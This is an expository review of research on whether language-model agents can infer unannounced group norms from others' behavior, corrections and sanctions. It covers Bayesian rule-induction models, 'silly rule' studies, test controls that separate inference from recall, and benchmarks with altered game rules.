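# How language-model agents infer unannounced house rules from behavior, corrections and penalties

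## What a house rule is and how a test can show that one was inferred

A house rule is a local convention that a group follows and enforces but has not stated to the newcomer. A care worker on a first day has to work out where to walk without disturbing residents, when somebody may change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and adds that a care robot in the same common room would have to do the same, since nobody has written the expectations down.

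Researchers now ask whether language-model agents can do what the care worker does. A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and generates text. An agent connects such a model to a chat, a code editor or a simulated world, so that its output becomes action. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and these normally stay fixed once people use the model. An agent that picks up a house rule on the job must therefore do so by in-context induction, which means inferring a general rule from evidence in the model's input, with no change to its weights. The rival explanation is recall, which can produce the same behavior. In recall, the agent complies because training already supplied the rule, or a habit that happens to fit it.

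In a typical test, the agent under study is the newcomer. The other members of the simulated community, called background agents, know the rule and usually follow it. Suppose the snack queue in the care home has to run along the window. Each resident who queues there gives a demonstration, which is behavior by others that follows the rule and that the learner can observe. A newcomer who queues by the door may meet a sanction, a penalty or sign of disapproval after a breach, such as a point deduction, mockery, silence or refusal to answer. A colleague who says "not there" gives a correction, a statement that an action was wrong, with or without the reason. All this happens within an episode, which is one continuous run of a task from a fresh start to its end.

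In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell use the term "normative competence" for the wider skill of detecting sanctions, attributing them to the behavior that caused them, and adjusting later actions. Attribution is the hard part because, as Wynn, Satija and colleagues observe in *Reading the Room* (2026), people often punish by silence, avoidance or exclusion, without showing the offender which rule was at stake. For example, a frown at a newcomer in the snack queue could be about their place in line, what they ordered or what they were wearing.

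### Possible, permitted and merely usual

An agent can break a house rule and be penalized afterwards, whereas a chess program rejects an illegal move. For example, a newcomer who breaks a rule by queueing by the door still gets the snack, and the penalty follows. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* similarly distinguishes a controller that stops forbidden actions from agents that reward and penalize one another. Li and colleagues build this distinction into their test, a grid world with places such as a café, where a newcomer can take any open path to its goal but is publicly sanctioned if the path breaks the rule. They define a norm as a public classification of behavior into permissible and impermissible that rests on observable sanctions, not on physical constraints or the agent's own task.

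An agent can find walls and locked doors by bumping into them, without any notion of a community. But when a forbidden action is physically possible, the only evidence of the rule is what other people do and how they react. Completing the task doesn't show that the agent inferred the rule, because it could have broken the rule along the way. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) distinguishes between sanctions as evidence that a norm exists and sanctions as a reason to comply with it. An agent may infer the norm from a sanction and still have no motive to follow it.

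A newcomer also has to tell a rule from a regularity that nobody enforces. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. They also make far more arrows than they need. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips but used only nine arrows, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An observer who wanted only to learn how to make a working arrow would leave out much of this as waste. But the village mocks one man who uses brightly colored feathers and makes his arrows 2.3 meters long, while other men's are between 1.4 and 1.7 meters. The mockery is better evidence of a rule than the similarity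 of the other men's arrows, because it shows that the village enforces how arrows are made.

This is still imperfect evidence, because the man departs from custom in both length and color and is also the only man who does not socialize with the rest of the village. His case alone cannot show which of these differences draws the mockery. A newcomer who copies everything to be safe will comply, but will also copy behavior that the group neither requires nor enforces, which is called over-imitation. An agent that does this has learned how the group behaves but not which behaviors it requires.

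### Why familiar norms make a poor test

An agent that behaves well in a simulated church or cinema may not have inferred any rules there, because current models already contain a great deal of knowledge about such places. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) measured this knowledge in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviors (such as laughing, reading and belching) with 15 situations (such as on a bus, in church and at a job interview) to get 555 scenarios. In a survey, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked each model five times to estimate the average rating for every scenario, and averaged its answers. They scored both models and people by mean absolute error, the average distance from the group's mean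 rating.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants with a larger error | The same, with estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The rounded column is the fairer one because participants could answer only in whole numbers. A deeper objection is that people gave their own opinions, while the models predicted an average. Strimling and colleagues reply that a judgment of appropriateness is largely a report on a shared standard. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) addressed the objection more directly in a follow-up with overlapping authorship, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*. They asked 320 people to estimate the population average as well, and six models still clearly beat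 the average person. Many participants gave extreme verdicts of right or wrong even when the question was about an average.

In one error, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, compared with people's rating of 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took this to mean reading hymns and scripture, while the model interpreted it as reading a private book. Different models also erred in the same direction, as one might expect if they all learned from similar text.

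Stored knowledge of this kind is weaker for less familiar societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared estimates from GPT-5 and three newer models with survey ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with correlations between estimates and survey ratings, averaged over scenarios, of 0.23 to 0.33. When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were closest to their own estimates for the United States in three cases out of four, and second closest in the fourth.

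Both findings are reasons not to use familiar norms as test material. An agent that keeps quiet in a simulated American cinema may have inferred nothing, because it already knew the norm. When a new group departs from the usual pattern, the agent's default is probably wrong, and this is when inference would be useful. To show that an agent inferred a rule, a tester needs one that the agent could not have learned in training.

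### Silly rules

Such rules exist outside the laboratory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, and silly if it does not. A speed limit is important because it lowers other people's risk of an accident. A dress code is silly in this sense because it protects nobody, even though the group may enforce it just as strictly and attach great meaning to it.

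Their answer is that silly rules give members information about each other. In their model, a group consists of punishers, who always act against a breach, and non-punishers, who never do, and no member knows the proportions. At each step the model picks two members at random and makes one the potential victim and the other a bystander. An outsider then obeys the rule in force if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers lose a small amount each time they signal that they are punishers. Any member may quit and receive zero, so, ignoring losses from signaling, staying is better than quitting only if more than half of the bystanders are punishers.

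Members estimate that share by counting. A member who has seen α punishers and β non-punishers, including the starting values that express an initial belief, puts the chance that the next bystander will punish at α/(α + β). Encounters involving silly and important rules both add to the count, but only the important ones put anything at risk. The model adds silly encounters without removing important ones, so if silly encounters make up a share d of the total, a member goes through 1/(1 − d) encounters for each important one, or ten when d is 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, when signaling is free, the value of perfect information about the group falls to zero as d approaches 1, because members of a group with a high share of silly rules learn almost everything they need before they have risked much.

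Simulations with groups of 100 agents show when silly rules help. When members were already confident, and correct, that 60 percent of the group punished violations, silly rules were a burden. As the signaling cost rose, the groups with the most silly rules shrank and collapsed first. When members were less confident but the true share was still 60 percent, silly rules helped. With a low signaling cost, about three quarters of the groups with many silly rules (d = 0.9) survived 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average, while groups with few silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilized. When the true share dropped to 40 percent, membership was no longer worthwhile, and groups with many silly rules dissolved faster, which was better for their members. These results assume that a bystander who punishes violations of silly rules also punishes violations of important ones.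 If people enforced a rule about hats but ignored theft, a member could not learn from seeing the hat rule enforced whether theft would be punished.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, removed the ready-made punishers and let agents learn everything by trial and error. Groups of eight agents foraged in a small grid world for berries of 24 colors, worth 4 points each. One color was poisonous, but the poison acted only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of every later berry to 1, so an agent could hardly trace the harm to its source. Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. The first of the experiment's three versions had no taboo. The second made the poisonous berry taboo. Eating it changed how the eater looked to the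 others, and any agent that then hit the marked eater with the beam received 35 points, a net gain of 15. The third also made one harmless berry taboo, with the same marking and reward.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), agents never learned to avoid poisonous berries without a taboo against eating them. They avoided the poison better with a second, pointless taboo than with the useful one alone. Late in training, agents with both taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. They also kept punishing accurately, while some populations with only the useful taboo went back to punishing agents who had done nothing. The researchers attribute the benefit to practice, since a pointless rule gives agents more occasions to learn how to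 enforce rules in general. The extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of training, perhaps because agents kept losing points by enforcing a useless rule after they had learned how to enforce rules.

Neither paper shows a newcomer inferring a house rule. In the 2018 model everybody knows the rules from the start, and in the foraging game the environment marks offenders and the agents learn by changing their weights over many episodes. The papers do give a reason to think that arbitrary, strictly enforced rules are a normal part of social life. Test designers borrow silly rules partly for that reason and partly for the more practical reason that nobody can deduce such a rule from general knowledge or from a wish to be considerate. Wynn and colleagues, for example, use communities that replace the word "because" with the invented word "brimble", a custom unlikely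 to appear in any training text.

### Controls that separate inference from recall

The first safeguard is to make the rule's content arbitrary, but a model's default behavior may still satisfy it. Some of the rules that Wynn and colleagues use are ordinary formatting instructions, such as writing more than 400 words, which a model that is long-winded by default could follow without noticing the rule. A tester can rule this out by running the same kind of situation in two groups with opposite rules, because no fixed habit can satisfy both. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) do this in *SCENE* with chat groups, one of which expects only an emoji reaction while the other expects a written reply in the same situation.

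Another check is to run the same test without demonstrations. If the newcomer complies just as often without having seen anyone follow the rule, its compliance doesn't come from watching others. Only the difference in compliance between the two conditions can count as learning from others.

Tests also need a control for failure, because an agent may infer the rule correctly and then break it through poor planning or forgetfulness. In a stated-rule control, the tester tells the model the rule at the outset. If the model complies when told the rule but fails when it has to infer it, the problem is inference. A model that fails in both conditions has at least a problem with following the rule.

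To catch over-imitation, testers add a distractor, an irrelevant behavior that background agents display and nobody enforces. The difficulty of the test depends on how many agents display it. Wynn and colleagues give quirks to individual background agents, so a careful newcomer can see that other members lack the quirk and are not penalized. Li and colleagues give every background agent the same unrelated habit, so the newcomer can't tell the habit from a rule by how common it is. It has to notice which departures draw a sanction, if necessary by leaving the habit out and seeing that no sanction follows.

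Finally, the tester can present new situations after learning. Li and colleagues end the learning phase, give the newcomer only its own last written statement of the rule, and change everyone's starting positions and goals, sometimes in a layout new to it. The newcomer can no longer revise its belief, so it cannot learn during the test, and the changed positions and goals make a memorized route of little use. They also choose situations where the shortest path to the goal always breaks the rule, so an agent that ignores the rule cannot pass by luck.

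## How an ideal learner would infer a rule from behavior and sanctions

To judge how well a language model infers a house rule, one needs to know how much the evidence allows anybody to infer. Bayes' rule supplies that standard. In words, the odds of a hypothesis after some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In symbols, with R for "the rule exists" and E for the evidence:

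P(R | E) / P(not R | E) = [P(R) / P(not R)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | not R)]

P(E | R) is the probability of E if R is true. The first bracket is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a newcomer to the care home watches people walk through the common room, where the shortest path crosses a patch of floor. If a rule forbids crossing the patch, people walk around it with probability 0.95. If there is no rule, they walk around it for their own reasons with probability 0.2. One detour multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. Three detours by people who choose independently multiply the odds by 4.75³, or about 107. A crossing has probability 0.05 under the rule and 0.8 without it, so it divides the odds by 16, which offsets almost two detours.

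The factor of 107 multiplies the newcomer's initial odds that the rule exists; it is not the final odds. A newcomer who began with 5 percent confidence, or odds of 1 to 19, reaches odds of 5.6 to 1 after three detours, a probability of 85 percent. A fourth detour raises the probability to 96 percent.

The two brackets also separate recall from inference. Recall sets the prior odds, while in-context induction changes the odds through the likelihood ratio. An agent that starts out 85 percent sure of the rule and one that starts at 5 percent and sees three detours end up with the same belief, and probably behave alike. To tell recall from inference, testers choose arbitrary rules, which keep the prior low, and compare runs with and without demonstrations.

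The figure of 0.2 matters as much as the 0.95, because people act on desires as well as rules. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 people in the United States about two short scenes, one with a diner who might return a tray and one with a walker who might drop litter. Participants thought a norm less likely after they saw somebody breach it, and more likely again once a bystander objected. A Bayesian model in which both norms and desires influence action had a correlation of 0.94 with their average judgments across the two scenes, while a version without desires had correlations of only 0.38 and 0.46. Many participants were sure of the norm before anybody in the scene acted, which made it hard to detect any learning from compliance.

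### A learner that works out the probabilities for itself

A real newcomer isn't told probabilities like 0.95 and 0.2, and has many possible rules to consider. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* describes a learner that computes the probabilities by planning. The setting is a Markov game, in which several agents act at once, the current state and their joint actions determine the probability of each next state, and each agent receives its own reward. The paper adds norms to this game, defining a norm as a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 1 for a breach and 0 for compliance. Each agent holds beliefs about which set of norms the whole group mostly follows. It also incurs an internal penalty for breaching a norm, weighted by its confidence that the norm exists.

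In the game, agents gather apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow back faster where other apples surround them, and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has some land marked on the map as its territory, but others can physically enter it. An agent's appearance shows its role as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

The learner considers 68 candidate norms, of which 31 are prohibitions and 37 are obligations. A prohibition combines an action with a forbidden result, such as moving onto a cell that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 percent dirty must clean it within 20 steps. Many candidates differ only in a threshold, such as 30, 35 or 40 percent dirt.

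After each step the learner updates its belief in every possible set N of norms:

P_new(N) ∝ π(a | h, s, N) × P_old(N)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; the learner rescales the results to add up to 1. The term π is the probability that the other agents would take the actions a, given the history h, the state s and the norms N. To calculate it, the learner assumes that the others know N for certain and plan accordingly, so it doesn't have to guess what each of them believes about the norms. It gives each action open to another agent a value Q, which counts future rewards and points lost for breaches, and makes the action's probability proportional to exp(Q). In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's settings, breaching a prohibition loses 1 point, so a prohibition makes a breach less probable, relative to the alternatives, by a factor of about 2.7, other things being equal, and a single action is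 therefore weaker evidence than a detour in the care home.

An exact calculation is out of reach, since 68 norms form about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets. The learner instead keeps one probability for each norm, and updates it as if that norm were the only one in force:

P_new(ν) ∝ π(a | h, s, ν) × P_old(ν)

This technique, a mean-field approximation, reduces the work to 68 separate updates. It also causes one of the learner's typical errors.

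### What the learner got right and wrong

In the first experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents that followed five norms. The learner gave every candidate norm a starting probability of 5 percent and complied with a norm once its confidence in that norm reached 95 percent. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran each condition 13 times. The learner acquired most of the five norms within an episode of 300 steps. Earlier agents that learned by trial and error, without a model of the game, had needed millions of steps.

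The learner also accepted many norms that nobody followed. A quarter of the way through the episode, it had found 25 percent of the real norms on average, and 47 percent of the norms it had accepted were real. By the end it had found 83 percent of the real norms, but only 32 percent of those it had accepted were real. These averages imply that it finished with roughly 13 norms, about four of them real. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, 6 percent of the norms the learner accepted were real.

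Some false rules came from how the game unfolded. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anybody move while the river was more than 55 percent dirty, and it inferred that moving was then forbidden. Other false rules arose because the approximation scores each norm separately. An exact learner that already believes in a duty to clean at 30 percent dirt has less reason to infer a second duty at 40 percent from the same cleaning, whereas the approximate learner credits both.

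The learner made the opposite mistake with the farmer's duty to pay a cleaner, placing too little confidence in a real rule because it was hard to follow. Farmers had to chase their cleaner around the map to pay in apples and often failed, so after 300 steps the learner's average confidence in this duty was only 0.4.

Another experiment tested whether norms survive when members die. Six agents shared the three roles, two to a role, and when one reached the end of its lifespan, a newborn with low confidence in every norm replaced it. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, although the lone learner had needed only 300 to acquire most of them. A newborn had only one other agent from which to learn the duties of its role. Agents in this experiment also resampled the norms they followed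 every ten steps, in proportion to their beliefs, so an unsure agent might set off to clean the river and give up halfway, which left the next generation less to learn from.

With all five norms in force, the agents collected more apples in total and fewer fields dried out. The cleaning duties contributed most. The prohibitions on picking in sparse orchards had little effect, perhaps because the apples agents left unpicked offset the later gains.

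### Adding sanctions to the example

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan discuss sanctions but leave them out of their experiments, so their learner relies on behavior alone. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues do model sanctions in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), and the illustrative calculation below extends the care-home example using their formula and starting values. They assume a 0.99 chance that somebody notices a breach and a 0.99 chance that a noticed breach is sanctioned, so the chance that a breach is sanctioned is about 0.98. They also allow a 0.01 chance of a stray punishment at any step, from malice or personal taste.

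If the rule exists, a sanction follows a crossing with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.98. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.01. A sanction therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 98, and the absence of one divides them by 50. The table shows how these factors change when members miss more breaches or punish more often without cause.

| Chance that a breach draws a sanction for breaking the rule | Chance of a stray punishment | A sanction multiplies the odds by | No sanction divides the odds by |
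|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 98 | 50 |
| 50% | 1% | 51 | 2 |
| 10% | 1% | 11 | 1.1 |
| 98% | 10% | 10 | 50 |
| 98% | 50% | 2 | 50 |

When a group fails to punish some breaches, both a sanction and the absence of one become weaker evidence about the rule, but the absence is weakened much more. If half of all breaches go unpunished, a sanction is still strong evidence that a rule exists, while an unpunished act is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Stray punishments make a sanction weaker evidence but don't affect the evidence from its absence.

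When somebody else crosses, the crossing itself is also evidence, and it divides the odds of a ban by 16. With reliable enforcement, a sanctioned crossing by a resident therefore multiplies the odds by only about 6 (98/16), and an unsanctioned one divides them by about 800. An unsanctioned crossing all but rules out a reliably enforced ban that applies to that resident, but there could still be a ban for other people, or one that nobody was there to enforce. If members sanction only one breach in ten, even a sanctioned crossing lowers the odds slightly, because a crossing is so unlikely under the rule.

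When the newcomer itself crosses, its decision is no evidence against the rule, because it did not know the rule, so a sanction counts at the full factor of 98. An ideal newcomer learns about as much from one such sanction as from three detours by others, but it also incurs a penalty. A good learner would use both sources, whereas Li and colleagues find that current language-model agents rely on their own breaches and fail to learn from others' compliant moves.

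People can also learn rules from sanctions against others. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes a sanction as a signal of what is normative to everyone who observes or hears about it. But observers have to decide how far to trust the punisher. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, measured these judgments in online experiments and reproduced them with a Bayesian model. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), the experiments used invented villages where authorities punished acts with no obvious real-world counterpart. Participants were sometimes told that the offender was the authority's ally or competitor. They revised their views of the act and the authority together, so observers with different starting beliefs drew different lessons from the same punishment. In the table, a punisher who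 seems to lash out half the time belongs in the last row, where a sanction only doubles the odds.

### Rules that fit the same evidence

So far the newcomer has compared one rule with no rule, but any finite set of observations fits several rules. Suppose everyone it has seen walk around the patch was a member of staff. A ban on the patch for everyone and a ban for staff only both predict each of those detours with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio between the two bans is therefore 1, and seeing more staff detours would not change it.

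The newcomer needs a case where the two rules make different predictions, and one such case can outweigh any number of repetitive observations. If a resident walks around the patch, the odds shift by a factor of 4.75 toward the general ban. If a resident crosses it and nobody objects, the odds shift by a factor of about 800 toward the staff-only ban, assuming reliable enforcement.

When people point out breaches of a rule, the offenders' identities can help a learner infer whom the rule covers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, showed 480 adults an island inhabited, in most conditions, by two invented groups. Four individuals, all from one group and all wearing the same item of clothing, appeared with the label "This is against the rule". Members of the other group wore the item too. If the rule covered everyone and the examples were drawn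 at random from all breaches, the chance that all four would come from a group making up 20 percent of the island would be 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. For a group making up 80 percent, it would be 41 percent. The same four examples are therefore much stronger evidence of a group-specific rule when the group is small.

As predicted, participants extended the rule to the other group less often when the offenders' group was the small one (28 percent of the time) than when it was the large one (48 percent). An ideal learner with no initial preference between the two rules would have done so about 0.1 and 29 percent of the time, respectively. People seem to start with a preference for rules that apply to everyone, and children aged five and six mostly applied the rule to everyone whatever the size of the group. Some such preference is necessary because likelihood alone always favors the narrowest rule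 that fits, which in this case would forbid the item only to the four offenders.

Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, build such preferences into the prior. Their learner searches an unlimited space of rules generated by a small grammar, which gives "no norm" a prior probability of one half and favors short, general rules over long, specific ones. The learner watches a simulated robot arm move five blocks among three zones. Some rules are still impossible to tell apart. The only green block is square, so prohibiting green squares in zone 1 has exactly the same effect as prohibiting any green block there.

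The difference does not matter for that task, but it would if somebody added a green triangle. Compliance in the original setting therefore cannot show which rule an agent has inferred, and a tester has to change the situation so that the candidate rules require different actions.

### When the others are a poor guide

The ideal learner infers rules reliably only if its assumptions about the people it watches are accurate. Their mistakes are the easiest problem to handle. Cranefield and colleagues assume that a fixed share of agents ignore the rule and choose as they would without it, so a single breach cannot reduce a rule's probability to zero. In the care home, the 0.95 probability of a detour under the rule corresponds to about 6 percent of people ignoring it. If 30 percent ignore it, that probability falls to 0.76. Three detours then multiply the odds that the rule exists by 55 instead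 of 107, and one crossing divides them by about 3 instead of 16.

Cranefield and colleagues tested their learner on simulated journeys through a network of 35 points with seven hidden norms. The learner saw both routes and sanctions, and adopted its 18 highest-ranked candidate norms. When travelers ignored the real norms 1 percent of the time, 65 percent of the routes the learner generated after 20 observations complied with those norms, and it allowed 96 percent of all compliant routes. When travelers ignored the norms 30 percent of the time, the figures were 67 and 85 percent. When they always ignored the norms, so that only sanctions could reveal them, the figures were still 57 and 74 percent. The 65 percent in the 1 percent condition is less impressive than it looks, because it was already 63 percent after one observation, so most of the learning in that condition was about what the norms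 permitted.

When enough behavior ignores a norm, "no norm" becomes the better explanation. In Cranefield and Dhiman's block task, which had no sanctions, this happened in some trials once at least a quarter of the robot's runs ignored the norm. Following the rule that turned up most often in the learner's search still produced mostly compliant behavior, even when that rule was not the true one.

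A shared habit is harder to distinguish from a rule. Suppose people avoid the patch because the floor there is cold. They detour with probability 0.95, just as they would under a rule, so no number of detours can separate the two explanations. In the terms of *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), such a habit is a convention but not a norm, because no pattern of sanctions backs it. The newcomer therefore has to see whether somebody who crosses the patch is sanctioned. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner never sees a sanction, so it cannot make this check, and a language-model agent that ignores sanctions is equally vulnerable to over-imitation.

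The other members may also be unsure of the rules. If the second and third people in the common room walked around the patch only because they had watched the first, the newcomer has seen one independent choice and should multiply the odds by 4.75, not 107. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners don't allow for this, since each assumes that the others already know the norms. In their last experiment, three learners started without any experienced agents and with little confidence in any norm. Each tried out norms it thought possible, and the others took its behavior as evidence that the norms existed. Within 300 steps the group converged on shared norms, many of them silly. In nearly half of the runs, one of these was a prohibition on moving while facing east. By the end, the agents believed in this rule and had a motive to comply.

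## Familiar games and tasks with altered rules

An experienced chess player has a strong prior about how a knight moves. An ideal learner gives up such a prior once evidence or an explicit instruction contradicts it. Researchers test whether language models do the same by changing a rule of a familiar game or task.

### When the prompt states the new rule

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, introduced the method with eleven tasks. Each task has a default version with the usual conditions and a counterfactual version that changes a condition but needs the same general procedure. For example, they moved two-digit addition from base 10 to other bases, numbered Python list positions from 1 instead of 0, and swapped the starting squares of knights and bishops in chess. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, so 14 + 25 is 40 instead of 39. A model that has learned the general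 procedure for addition only has to carry at nine, while a model that has memorized base-10 sums will answer 39. Only sums that carry in base 9 distinguish the two models, since sums such as 12 + 13 have the same answer in both bases.

A wrong answer could also mean that the model misread the instructions, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check to each task, an easier question whose answer depends on the changed condition. In base 9, they asked which number follows a given one (20 comes straight after 18). GPT-4, generally the strongest of the four models tested, passed this check 90 percent of the time. Yet when it reasoned step by step, it got 98 percent of the sums right in base 10 and only 39 percent in base 9. In chess, it had to judge whether four-move openings were legal. With the swapped setup, it always named the new starting squares correctly, but its accuracy was only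 54 percent, compared with 88 percent for the normal setup and 50 percent for guessing.

Wu and colleagues place reasoning and reciting on a continuum and don't conclude that GPT-4 was only reciting. Models beat chance on most of the altered tasks, and those that did better on the default versions usually did better on the altered ones too, which suggests some transferable skill. Other results suggest memory. GPT-4 scored 74 percent in base 16, which is common in programming, and did worse in base 9, even though base 9 is closer to base 10. When the numbers went from two digits to four, its accuracy fell by 15 points in base 10, but by more than half in base 9, to 15 percent. Some of the gap between default and altered scores may arise because the altered task is harder in itself. Sums in base 9, for instance, have slightly more digits on average.

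The prompt states the altered rule, so the model doesn't have to infer it. The test measures whether the model can override a habit, which makes it a kind of control where the rule is stated. Wu and colleagues added worked examples in one experiment, but even these showed the procedure, not the rule. Sixteen of them raised GPT-4's base-9 accuracy to 88 percent.

GPT-4's scores are now out of date, but newer models still show the gap. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave eleven models programs in a small language, along with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final values of the variables. One condition swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that + subtracted and − added. Another kept the usual operations but wrote them with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models rarely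 encounter in training. In a preliminary check, most models matched the formal rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly. The table shows the percentage of short programs (typically about 19 lines) that five of the models each got right.

| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped symbols | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
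| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |

Both altered conditions force the model to consult the rules, but only the swapped symbols conflict with a habit. The difference between the last two columns therefore measures fairly directly how much the habit interferes. The interference also depends on how the rules are presented, since QwQ scored 71 percent on the swapped symbols when the rules were written in another formal notation. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost little accuracy on short programs, but on machine-generated programs of around 800 lines its accuracy fell from 69 percent to 39 percent with swapped symbols and 47 percent with unfamiliar ones. Habit explains only part of that drop, and newer models may do better.

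Arithmetic in unusual bases is still difficult for open models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight of them 32 attempts at each problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. The models solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but on average a model failed all 32 attempts at 40 percent of the base-7 multiplication problems. Multiplication is harder than addition in any base, but the models left fewer multiplication problems unsolved in base 10 than in base 7.

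Other studies keep the rules the same and change how familiar the game looks. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), models proposed illegal moves far more often as positions became less familiar, and extra reasoning did not eliminate the problem, even in GPT-5. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), however, models played tic-tac-toe about as well when it was disguised as other games with the same structure, including one in which a player wins with three numbers that add up to 30. The models often identified the original game in their reasoning, so they may have used what they already knew about tic-tac-toe.

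Tests with invented languages fit the idea of a continuum. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), models followed made-up translation rules substantially but incompletely, and did worse as the mappings became less familiar. A model may also interpret an unusual condition correctly and still not apply it. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), reasoning models replaced the stated setup of a simple card puzzle with a more familiar, two-card one.

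### Special rules hidden in records of play

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave eight models transcripts of chess, Texas hold'em, dice games and blackjack without stating the rules, and asked them to describe the rules in words. Each game combined normal rules with special ones the researchers invented. In chess, four of the eight kinds of piece moved in mostly familiar ways. The other four moved in odd ways, such as any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Each chess piece appeared at least three times in a transcript. One special hold'em rule ranked five consecutive prime numbers above three of a kind.

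Most models scored above 90 percent on the normal rules. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, scored 55 to 65 percent on one of the special chess rules, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25 percent. Jin and colleagues found similar gaps in the other three games.

The high scores on normal rules are weak evidence of induction, because a model needs little evidence to recognize a move it knows from ordinary chess, such as the knight's L-shaped jump. The models could not rely on piece names, since the researchers assigned the movements at random. One sample transcript opens with a king making a knight's move.

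The comparison between the two groups of models also has weaknesses. GPT-4o judged whether each answer meant the same as the true rule, by a majority of three votes. It was one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers, and it belonged to the group that scored higher. The models also differed in size as well as reasoning, since the version of DeepSeek-R1 tested had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

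Jin and colleagues explain their finding with a mathematical model in which each step of reasoning updates a belief. If e(k) is the distance between the belief and the right answer after k steps, then

e(k) = (1 − γα) × e(k−1) − γ × ε(k)

Here α is the relevance of the sub-question the model generates, γ is the weight given to the model's answer, and ε(k) is the random error in that answer. Each step adds new random error. It also shrinks the existing error if the sub-question is relevant, or enlarges it if the sub-question is misleading (negative α). Jin and colleagues conclude that the expected error is U-shaped, falling as reasoning gets longer up to some length and then rising.

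Their own formula contradicts this in the simplest case. When α and γ are constant and positive, the expected squared error after N steps works out as

E(N) = C + (b − C) × ρ^(2N)

where b is the initial squared error, ρ = 1 − γα lies between 0 and 1, and C is the level at which new noise and correction balance. This expression moves steadily toward C and never turns around. More reasoning hurts only if the first guess was already better than C.

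Two annotators reviewed each reasoning failure. Of DeepSeek-R1's 1,109 failures in chess, 47 percent involved misplaced arithmetic, such as treating board positions as quantities. Another 22 percent generalized from too few examples, and 17 percent introduced rules that nothing in the transcript supported. Only 7 percent came from stopping too early or too late, and this share stayed below 8 percent for every model and game in the analysis. The models usually failed because of errors in the content of their reasoning, and much less often because of its length.

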